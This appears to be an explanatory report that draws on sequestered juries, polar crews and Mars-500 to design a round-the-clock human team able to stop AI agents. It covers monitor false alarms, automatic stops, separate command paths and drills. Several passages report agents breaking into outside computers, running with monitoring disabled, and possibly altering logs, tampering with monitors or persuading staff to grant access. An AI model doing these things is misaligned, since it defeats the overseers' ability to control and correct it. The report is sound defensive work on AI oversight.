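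The Independent reported that 13 members of the panel at first refused to leave the hotel the next day, in protest at losing the three deputies, and that at least 11 then came to court in black. Some jurors resented the guards, but the guards had apparently become important to others, who had seen little of anyone else for three months.

The jury also lost most of its original members. Only four of the 12 remained by the end, according to A&E (2025). The court had started with 12 alternates and used ten, so three more departures would have left fewer than 12 jurors. The woman who couldn't take it anymore was among those who left, but sequestration did not cause every departure. Ito removed one man because he worked for Hertz, a company that Simpson had advertised, and removed Harris for allegedly concealing an incident of domestic abuse.

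After 133 days of testimony, the jurors took less than four hours to find Simpson not guilty. Some lawyers and social scientists blamed sequestration for the haste. Lionel Cryer, a juror who had needed hospital treatment for high blood pressure during the trial, said sequestration had made him "stir-crazy" and that he was unsure whether it had been worthwhile. Munsterman suggested instead that people who live together for months learn what the others think from a raised eyebrow, even if they obey the rule against discussing the case. The deliberation may also have been short because most jurors already doubted the prosecution's case, but one jury is not enough to show which explanation is right.

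### Whether sequestration improves verdicts

There is no good evidence that sequestered juries reach better verdicts than other juries. Judges sequester juries in the most notorious cases, so a simple comparison with other trials would be misleading, and nobody seems to have made a careful one.

There is some evidence that publicity biases jurors, which is the problem sequestration is meant to solve. Steblay and colleagues (1999) pooled 44 experimental tests with more than 5,700 participants and found that people who had seen negative publicity about a defendant were modestly more likely to judge him guilty. But they studied pretrial publicity, and sequestration comes too late to keep jurors from seeing it. The Simpson jurors entered their hotel seven months after the murders, when most people in Los Angeles had already heard a great deal about the case.

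New York once required jurors in criminal trials to stay together overnight during deliberations. In 1995 the state let judges send them home between sessions, except in trials for the most serious felonies. Lippman reported in *Separation and Sequestration of Deliberating Juries in Criminal Trials* that the increase in mistrials (trials that end without a valid verdict) predicted by critics did not happen. The state saved more than $1.85 million, and people whose family or religious obligations kept them from spending nights away could now serve.

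This is useful evidence that routine sequestration achieved little. It doesn't establish whether sequestration helps in a notorious murder trial, because the law didn't cover the most serious crimes and mistrial counts don't measure wrongful convictions.

Isolation may also distort decisions. Defence lawyers worry that jurors will rush to a verdict so they can go home, or favour the prosecution because government officers look after them. Prosecutors worry that a juror who has come to hate the others will hold out from spite. Isolated people also find ways around the rules. Munsterman described one jury that built a television aerial from a coat hanger to watch forbidden programmes.

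Sequestration therefore looks reasonable for protecting jurors from threats, or from a burst of publicity during a short deliberation. The case for keeping jurors in a hotel for nine months is much weaker, because their misery grows with time and may affect the verdict.

### Winter crews in Antarctica

People who winter at an Antarctic station may be unable to leave for months, even in an emergency. *Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica* lists the main strains as seeing the same few people, monotonous surroundings, confinement and a lack of privacy. According to *Sleep Quality Changes during Overwintering at the German Antarctic Stations*, many people develop winter-over syndrome, a mixture of poorer thinking, low mood and bad sleep that falls short of a clinical disorder.

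Diagnosable disorders are much less common. *Investigation of risk factors associated with the development of depressive symptoms*, a study of Japanese expeditions, cites a rate of 5.2% from earlier research. That is low for one person but less reassuring for a team. If each of ten people has a 5.2% chance of developing a disorder, and the cases are independent, the chance that at least one of them will do so is

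1 − 0.948¹⁰ ≈ 0.41,

or 41%. A station should therefore expect to deal with such a case every two or three winters.

Conflict between people is even more common. In *The role of circadian phase in sleep and performance*, a study of Antarctic winter crews, 29.6% of respondents reported at least moderate conflict in their relationships in the first month of winter, compared with 73.0% in the sixth. Conflict over how to work rose from 11.1% to 54.1%, and the share who thought their team at least moderately cohesive fell from 96.3% to 58.3%. These percentages seem to be based on only about 27 answers in the first month and 37 in the sixth, so part of the change may come from who chose to answer, but the rise is large enough that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

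The same people's depression scores did not change over the winter, and only one of the two anxiety questionnaires showed an increase. A manager who screened the crew only for mental illness could therefore fail to notice that its members were no longer getting along.

Studies differ on how much winter itself is to blame. According to preliminary results in *Antarctica challenges the new horizons in predictive, preventive, personalized medicine*, about 95% of the team at a Ukrainian station had poor sleep, headaches or low mood in winter, compared with about half in other seasons. But *Circadian Levels of Serum Melatonin and Cortisol* found that people at another station slept better in winter, and worst in the month after they arrived, when the sun never set. Altitude matters too. In *Living on the edge*, which draws on 24 interviews with people who had lived at polar stations or in simulated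 space missions, the worst complaints about sleep came from Concordia, a station so high that its crew is constantly short of oxygen. Isolated people with ordinary daylight and air would escape some of these problems.

Some people benefit from isolation. In a 2008 review of polar psychology, Palinkas and Suedfeld describe a follow-up of American navy men who had wintered in Antarctica. These men later had fewer first hospital admissions than men who had passed the same screening but served elsewhere. The navy did not assign the men at random, so those it sent may have been healthier to begin with. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a winter of isolation usually does lasting damage.

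### 520 days in a chamber

Mars-500 came closer to isolating the effects of confinement. Six men entered a sealed set of rooms in Moscow on 3 June 2010 to simulate a flight to Mars and came out on 4 November 2011. Three were from Russia, two from Europe and one from China. Messages to and from mission control took longer as the simulated spacecraft got farther from Earth.

In *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014) tracked the men's sleep with wrist monitors. Every week the men also answered questionnaires about mood, depression and conflict, and took two three-minute reaction-time tests. On average the crew did well, with low stress and no sign of depression. But the men, whom the researchers identified only by letters, differed greatly from one another.

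| Man | Sleep | Mood | Share of all conflicts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Split between night and daytime naps | No symptoms of depression | Small |
| B | Drifted on a 25-hour cycle | No symptoms of depression | Small |
| C | Normal | No symptoms of depression | Small |
| D | Normal | Almost no symptoms | Small |
| E | Regular, at night | Some symptoms in 93% of weeks | 51% |
| F | Worsening insomnia, 6.5 hours on average | Most stressed and tired | 34% |

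Only C and D finished the mission without any disturbance, and they were also the two men the others talked with most. A and B felt fine, but for a fifth of the mission at least one of them was asleep while the rest were awake, or awake while the rest slept.

E was the unhappiest, though his symptoms reached the level of mild or moderate depression in only eight of 74 weeks. Only F's performance suffered, and he accounted for 64% of the lapses in the reaction tests. A supervisor looking for low mood would have worried about E and might have left F at the controls.

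E may also just have been more candid. Before the mission, the men took a test of how far people exaggerate their own virtues. E scored 25 out of 100 and the others between 56 and 81, so some of the men who reported no problems may have had them.

The crew reported 41 conflicts with mission control and only eight with one another. Basner and colleagues suggest giving such crews more freedom to run their own affairs and involving controllers in their training. Confined people may find it safer to be angry with someone outside, which would also help explain the Simpson jurors' anger at their judge.

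Six men are too few to give a reliable rate for any of this. Two untroubled men out of six is compatible with a true share of about 4% to 78%. The men were also volunteers, free to leave, and knew help was on the other side of the wall.

### SANAE IV

In March 2025, the South African *Sunday Times* reported an email in which a member of the small wintering team at SANAE IV, South Africa's Antarctic station, pleaded for help. The writer accused a colleague of assaulting and threatening others and said they feared for their safety. The next ship was not due until about the end of the year.

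South Africa's environment department confirmed that it was dealing with an alleged assault on the team's leader and investigating an allegation of sexual harassment. The minister, Dion George, said the assault followed a dispute over a task that depended on the weather and required a schedule change. The department said the man had apologised in writing and agreed to further psychological evaluation. It left the team in place and arranged for psychologists to support its members remotely.

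Everyone on the team had passed background checks and a psychological assessment before leaving. Their leader was a party to the dispute, and his superiors were thousands of kilometres away. An isolated team needs someone outside it whom any member can complain to without going through the leader. It also needs a way to separate two people when neither can leave.

### What reduces the harm

The evidence for careful selection is indirect, because expeditions don't send unscreened people for comparison. At SANAE IV, people who had passed screening still came to blows. Mars-500 suggests that a trial of a few weeks might work better than an interview. More than half of the variation in the men's answers came from stable differences between them, and these appeared early in the mission. A short trial might therefore reveal who will cope badly with a much longer stay, though nobody tested that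 prediction on a second crew.

Training together may also help. In an earlier Moscow experiment, three crews of four who had not trained together beforehand shared a similar facility for up to 240 days, and one man left after a conflict at a New Year's party. The Mars-500 crew had trained together, and all six members stayed. The two experiments differed in many other ways, including the mix of nationalities and the presence of a woman, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

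The evidence on crew size is no better. A larger group makes it easier to avoid one disagreeable person and to replace someone who drops out, as the Simpson court had to do ten times. It also contains more pairs who might quarrel, with 45 pairs in a group of ten compared with 15 in a group of six.

Private contact with family seems to matter a great deal, judging by two California juries that each spent about two weeks in a hotel. The jurors in the 1993 trial of two men for beating Reginald Denny, a truck driver, could not make private phone calls. One ran down a corridor screaming in frustration because she could not talk to her boyfriend alone. In the 1989 trial of the serial killer Randy Kraft, jurors could telephone privately and close the door when guests visited, and their foreman said afterwards that sequestration had made things easier. The trials differed in other ways, and the Denny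 jurors had faced harassment outside the court. But allowing privacy does little harm unless a relative is likely to exert improper influence.

People also cope better when they know what will happen and when it will end. The National Center for State Courts cites a 1963 experiment in which volunteers preferred electric shocks they could predict and control to shocks they could not. It therefore advises judges to warn jurors early that they may be sequestered and to explain how sequestration will work. The Mars-500 crew knew the length of their mission before it began, whereas the Simpson jurors did not know when their trial would end, and it lasted months longer than some had expected. Laboratory shocks differ greatly from a polar winter or a trial, but telling people the end date takes little effort.

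Support after release is often recommended, but there is little evidence that it works. Hannaford-Agor, in *Court Security Includes Jurors*, suggests telling departing jurors about the symptoms of stress and how to contact one another. That seems harmless and sensible, but a compulsory counselling session may not be. A 2002 Cochrane review of 15 trials found that a single debriefing session after a traumatic event did not prevent post-traumatic stress disorder, and in one trial it appeared to increase the risk. Those trials concerned accidents and assaults, so they provide little evidence about people coming home from a long confinement, who may do better with help they can ask for over several months.

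### Secrecy without confinement

Most jurors go home every evening but are not allowed to discuss the case with their families, which some find hard. One told the National Center for State Courts that she could not take part in family dinners, because she could not explain why she was close to tears. Another had nightmares about photographs of a murder victim and called out in her sleep, but could not tell her husband what was wrong.

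Confinement can be a relief for people who have to keep a secret. A member of the Kraft jury, which had heard about the torture and killing of 16 young men, said it had been hard to go home and act like a normal person. The jurors were glad to move into the hotel for their deliberations. For at least two weeks, living in confinement with people who know the same secret may be easier than going home to people who don't.

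The best-known research on secrecy concerns personal secrets such as affairs and debts. In *The Experience of Secrecy* (2017), Slepian, Chun and Mason found that people rarely had to hide a secret in conversation, but their minds wandered to it far more often when they were alone or doing something else. People whose minds wandered to it more reported lower well-being, while how often they had to hide it made little difference. The studies were mostly surveys, so the explanation may be that unhappy people dwell more on their secrets.

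A work secret may be less of a burden than a personal one, because the person keeping it has usually done nothing shameful and has colleagues who share it. It can even be a source of pride. Costas and Grey argue in *Secrecy at Work* (2016) that shared secrets make people feel they belong to a select group, but also separate that group from everyone else. The evidence from missile crews can't show how much of a burden secrecy is by itself, because their officers also worked nights and feared their commanders.

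If brooding on a secret does more harm than concealing it, having someone to talk to might help staff, but practice at dodging questions over dinner will not help much. Slepian and Moulton-Tetlock (2019) found that people who had confided a secret felt better able to cope with it and reported higher well-being. An employer that forbids staff to talk about work at home could give them a counsellor who has the necessary clearance and does not report to their managers.

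## A staffing plan worked out

This plan is for a hypothetical AI developer with one main office. Its agents carry out a million runs a day in training, in tests and for its own staff, and its public products have customers that include hospitals. The company wants a team that can stop any of this at any hour. Every figure below that follows the word "assume" or "suppose" is a guess that a real developer would have to replace.

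### How many people fill a seat

A week has 168 hours, so two seats that are never empty need 336 hours of work. Assume that staff have a 40-hour week and lose, over the year, five weeks to leave, two to public holidays, one to sickness and three and a half to training. That leaves 40.5 working weeks, or an average of about 31 usable hours a week. The team therefore needs

336 / 31 ≈ 10.8,

or 11 people. A single seat would need six.

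Shift length hardly changes the size of the team, because the hours to fill are the same. Covering two seats takes 42 eight-hour shifts a week or 28 twelve-hour shifts. If each person stays half an hour to brief a successor, handovers add 21 hours a week with eight-hour shifts and 14 with twelve-hour shifts. Either way, the team needs 12 people, and each works about five nights a month, but the nights are four hours longer on twelve-hour shifts.

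Training matters more. If staff spend one week in five in training, as crews at many nuclear plants do, each person's usable time falls to about 26 hours a week and the team grows to 14.

| Two seats, always filled | Hours to fill per week | Usable hours per person | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| No handover time | 336 | 31 | 11 |
| 8-hour shifts with handover | 357 | 31 | 12 |
| 12-hour shifts with handover | 350 | 31 | 12 |
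| 8-hour shifts, one week in five in training | 357 | 26 | 14 |
| Three sites, 8-hour day shifts with handover | 357 | 31 | 12 (4 per site) |

Three sites eight time zones apart would eliminate night work with almost no extra staff. But one resignation and one illness would halve a four-person site. The staffing figures are also averages, so a team that only just meets them has nobody to spare when several people are away at once, as the missile force found after the cheating at Malmstrom.

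### The on-call alternative

Software companies usually keep their services running with on-call staff. Google's *Being On-Call* describes the arrangement for the engineers behind products such as Search and Gmail. Two people are on call at a time, and nobody should be on call more than a quarter of the time, so a team working week-long turns needs at least eight people. If the team is split between two sites, which can then cover each other's nights, Google suggests at least six people at each. A commentary published by USENIX, a computing association, notes that many teams made do with seven per site, and raises the question of whether a team that size has enough to do besides being on call.

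Google typically expects a response within five minutes for urgent services and 30 minutes for others. Great Circle's *How often should your engineers be on call* (2018), a consultancy's blog post, explains that an engineer with 30 minutes to respond can go out to dinner if she takes a laptop, but with five minutes she can barely leave home. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is stricter than Google's 30-minute response time, because a responder who needs half an hour to reach a keyboard has no time left to establish whether the alert is false.

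Google also says an engineer should have no more than two incidents in a 12-hour shift, because each takes about six hours of work on average, including the repairs and the written review afterwards. Engineers who are rarely on call lose touch with the system and discover the gaps in their knowledge during an emergency, so Google wants everyone on call at least once or twice a quarter.

On-call duty therefore needs eight people, compared with 14 for watch duty, and Google's engineers spend at least half their time on other projects. Whether the hypothetical company can use on-call duty depends mostly on how often the pager goes off.

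### How false alarms set the limit

Suppose the company's monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of its million daily runs, producing 1,000 false alerts a day. Reading them all at 30 minutes each would take 500 hours, or 62.5 eight-hour shifts, and require about 113 people. Two people on watch around the clock provide 48 hours a day, enough for 96 alerts if they do nothing else.

Real monitors produce workloads of this kind. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, about 100,000 a week. People read about 50 of them, after software has filtered and summarised the rest. Reading all 100,000 at half an hour each would take about 1,600 people. Anthropic's staff almost always finish a review within a week, which is useful for finding patterns but much too slow to stop an agent.

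The company has three ways to cope: filter the alerts, rank them, or stop flagged runs by default.

**Filter.** A second program discards alerts that look harmless. Suppose it passes on 2% of the false alerts and 90% of the real ones. The team then gets about 20 alerts a day but misses one real emergency in ten. Raising the monitor's threshold instead may not work. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that if some harmless runs receive the highest possible score, no threshold can push the false-alarm rate below their share. If that share is 0.1%, the company can't get below 1,000 alerts a day by raising the threshold, and would need a better monitor.

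**Ranking** the alerts lets people read them in order of priority without deleting any. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) takes this approach and keeps the monitor's original decisions in force while people check them. Ranking is safer than filtering, but a team that reads 96 alerts a day still leaves about 900 unread.

**Stop by default.** Software ends the flagged run, and people review it afterwards. Anthropic adopted a similar system for its tests after its own models broke into outside computers. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), when a classifier detects an escape attempt, it blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. If each false stop wastes $20 of computing, a thousand a day would cost $20,000, while 113 reviewers at an assumed $300,000 a year each would cost about $93,000 a day.

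So stopping by default is cheaper and much faster than reading everything, but it suits only work that is easy to repeat. The plan stops every flagged internal run by default. A filter then picks about 20 alerts a day for immediate human attention, and staff work through the rest in ranked order during office hours.

The plan also needs a rule for a surge in alerts. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that an incident with 5,000 flags would take years to clear at 50 a week. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when alerts exceed it, slowing the agents, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers. Because nobody can add reviewers at three in the morning, software pauses whichever type of run is producing the most alerts if ten have waited more than half an hour.

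### Where the cases agree and conflict

| Case | Shift | Who may stop | Independence | Isolation | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, since August 2026 | On call, length unpublished | Paged staff | Mixed, includes researchers | None described | Software flags; automatic stops partly built |
| US reactors | Commonly 12 hours | Operator at the controls | Plant employees with federal licences | Mild, from night work | Automatic trip and manual switch |
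| US control towers | Usually 8 hours, rotating | No comparable shutdown | Government staff | Night work, sometimes alone | No backup if everyone sleeps |
| Rocket ranges | Countdown and flight | Safety officer or software | Separate from the launch customer | Protected voice circuits | Increasingly complete |
| Offshore platforms | Day and night shifts | Now one named person; anyone for imminent danger | Weak, and weaker for contractors | Remote | Emergency valves, manual disconnect |
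| Missile crews | 24 hours, in pairs | Crews launch on orders | Inside the chain of command | Underground, secret | Deliberately manual |
| Sequestered juries | Days to months | None | Separate from both sides | Ordered by a judge | None |
| Polar crews | Months | None | Distant managers | Extreme | Not relevant |

People whose jobs include a real shutdown mostly agree that the person at the controls should be able to order it without permission. The offshore disasters show the danger of leaving people unsure of this authority. Reactors and rocket ranges also have limits set in advance, with a machine enforcing the clearest ones.

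The sources disagree on who else may stop operations. California allows only a refinery unit's qualified operator to shut it down, while Toyota lets any worker initiate a line stop. The reason is probably cost and skill, since a refinery can't restart in seconds as a car line can. The sources also disagree on shift length.

AI systems differ from all of these in at least three ways. They act faster. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote that safeguards must work "at the speed of the AI agents themselves", which no human team can do. They also produce far more text than a person can read. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read what OpenAI's agents wrote in 88 hours while solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow.

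AI systems may also mislead their overseers. The crew at Three Mile Island was misled by accident when a valve stuck, but an agent can alter a log or disable a monitor because doing so helps with its task. Precautions against random faults, such as a second sensor, are less reliable against an agent, which may tamper with both sensors.

Finally, AI systems run in many places at once, so a shutdown team, unlike a reactor crew, has to find out how many copies are running. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Some companies' agents now review other agents, so switching everything off could also switch off part of the monitoring.

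### Watch duty, with investigators on call

The plan keeps the earlier division between deciders, who control the shutdown switch, and investigators, who read what the agents write. Two deciders are on watch at all times, because twenty alerts a day would wake someone on call about seven times a night. The workload alone would not rule out on-call duty, since half an hour on each alert adds up to less work than Google's limit allows. A smaller developer with two or three alerts a day should probably choose on-call duty and spend the savings on better automatic stops.

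The deciders work eight-hour shifts, with no more than two night shifts in a row and at least 12 hours off before and after each one. To keep them from relying on each other, one handles alerts while the other checks that the monitors are still reporting. They swap every hour. Each may nap during a night shift while the other covers.

Eight investigators share an on-call rota modelled on Google's and work ordinary security or research jobs the rest of the time. When on call, they must respond within five minutes, and they get money or time off for having to stay at home.

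### Who may stop and who may restart

Either decider may stop anything internal without the other's agreement. By the earlier two-person arithmetic, this leaves far fewer missed stops than requiring both to agree, and a false stop here does little harm. The deciders must also pause an internal run if any employee demands it. This goes further than California's refinery rule because halting a test safely takes no skill on the employee's part.

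The public products need more care, since a false stop could hurt a patient. For these, only the deciders may act, and they start with the mildest measure on a written list, such as blocking an account or switching customers to an older model. Either decider may order a full shutdown if the measurements pass the highest level.

Two reviewers from outside the team that owns the run must agree before it restarts. The run stays off until they do, even if no reviewer can be reached. They use criteria that the company wrote before the incident, and the tests include a replay of the failure. OpenAI used such replays before restoring a paused model, and found that doing better on tests drawn from real failures led to safer behaviour in use.

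Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies list the decisions they will never delegate to an AI, and give shutdowns as one possible entry. The staffing plan puts restarts on that list but not stops, because it depends on automatic stops, and reserving stops for people would rule those out.

### What the deciders see

The deciders' screen shows numbers and no text written by an agent:

- connections to machines outside a run's permitted area;
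- new administrator accounts, and credentials in use by more than one run;
- the amount of data that supposedly separate runs exchange through shared storage;
- the number of runs that should be active, beside an independent count of those that are;
- the time since each monitor last reported;
- the number of unread alerts and the age of the oldest.

A silent monitor counts as an alert because, as Pistillo and colleagues note, OpenAI's agents have started work with monitoring disabled. The screen leaves out AI-written summaries because they can repeat an agent's excuses.

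Challenger is the best argument against such a narrow view, because the officer that day relied on television pictures that his rules had not anticipated. Under the plan, a decider may therefore stop a run for any reason, including a phone call from an investigator or a bad feeling about the graph. But once a measurement passes its limit, she may let the run continue only if other measurements prove the alert false.

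### Reporting line and command path

The head of the team reports to a board committee and has no superior in product or research. Deciders' bonuses do not depend on launches. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel for dissent in which someone else can argue an employee's case so that she stays anonymous, and the plan uses this channel for disputes about restarts.

Google's engineers can also hand responsibility for a service back to its developers if it generates too many pages, until it improves. A shutdown team can't hand its switch to the people who want the system to run, but it could refuse to cover a system whose monitor is too unreliable. Under the plan, a system without cover may not run unattended.

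The deciders send commands over a separate network, from computers that run no AI tools, using physical keys that an agent cannot copy. A second path, which shares no software with the first, cuts power or network connections at the data centre. People should write the stop program themselves, or at least check every line. This can no longer be assumed, since Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic was merging in November. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that advanced systems may talk people into granting extra permissions, so nobody may give an agent access to either path during an incident.

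Warnings to the board and the government also need their own channel. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a system that US agencies set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence. In its first year, the system cut the time these messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

### Drills, false stops and tenure

The team has one surprise drill a week, at a random hour. With two deciders on each shift and 14 on the rota, each decider faces about seven drills a year. Once a month, the drill ends with an actual shutdown of unimportant runs through both command paths. This tests whether the runs really stop, because a correct command can fail to take effect, as when Starship's software correctly issued its destruct command but the rocket kept flying.

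Staff also plant false evidence of an emergency among the ordinary alerts. American regulators already require clinical laboratories to process test samples alongside patients' samples, without knowing the correct results in advance. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the people who review AI monitors' alerts. Even a team that catches all 30 planted emergencies could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10%.

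No one may punish a decider for a false stop made in good faith, and reviews examine the system rather than the person, as Google's do. The team also reviews decisions not to stop, because people can misjudge familiar alerts. Google warns that an engineer who gets the same alert for the fourth time in a week will be tempted to assume it has the same harmless cause as before. At Anthropic, reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives. Drills are pass or fail, and the head of the team judges deciders on their whole drill record, because demanding perfect scores encouraged missile officers to cheat.

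Deciders serve for three years and then have a right to another job at the same grade. None of the older occupations provides good evidence for a particular limit, so three years is a compromise. People who stay for a decade may get too comfortable with the systems and the researchers, but people who leave after a year have barely learned the job. With 14 deciders, a three-year limit means training about five new ones a year. If training takes six months, the company has two or three trainees at any time, so it pays 16 or 17 people to keep 14 on the rota.

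### One night alert

Suppose that 400 runs of a hacking test share a storage server. The timeline is invented.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:12:00 | An agent tries to reach an outside address through the server |
| 03:12:20 | Software blocks the connection, ends the run, sounds an alarm and pages an investigator |
| 03:13 | The first decider sees a new administrator account on the server, which 399 other runs can reach |
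| 03:14 | A written rule covers unexplained administrator accounts, so she stops all 399 runs without asking anyone |
| 03:15 | The stop program reports success, but the second decider's independent counter shows traffic from three machines |
| 03:17 | He cuts those machines off by the second command path |
| 03:19 | The counter reads zero |
| 03:26 | The test's owner calls to say that it permits outside connections, and asks for a restart; the decider records this and refuses |
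| 03:50 | The investigator confirms the permission from the test's settings but cannot explain the account |
| 04:20 | He finds that another test uses the same server, and the deciders stop its 60 runs |
| 07:00 | The deciders brief the day shift, which repeats the main points back |
| 10:30 | Two reviewers learn that an engineer's maintenance script created the account, and approve a restart of 20 runs, then the rest |

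Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring three delays: from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to a person noticing it, and from then to a remedy. In this plan they are 20 seconds, 40 seconds and six minutes. When OpenAI's agent got online in September, the first two delays were also short, but the third was two and a half hours.

If nobody had acted, software would have stopped the 399 runs at 03:17, five minutes after the alarm. Only a recorded finding that the alert is false can cancel that countdown, so it continues even after someone acknowledges the alarm.

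The owner was right about the connection, but if the decider had accepted his explanation, she would have been right only by luck, because at 03:26 she could not distinguish his call from one made by an equally confident researcher whose agents had stolen the account.

The plan would have done worse against an agent that left messages in files it was allowed to write. That agent would have set off no alarm at 03:12, and the deciders could have noticed it only if traffic through shared storage looked unusual. The rule about administrator accounts comes from OpenAI's July incident, and the next incident may involve something that nobody tracks yet.

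This was a false stop. It cost about $9,200 in computing, at $20 a run, and two groups of researchers lost a morning. The reviewers do not count it against the decider. They ask engineers to register planned accounts in advance, so that the next one appears on her screen with an explanation.
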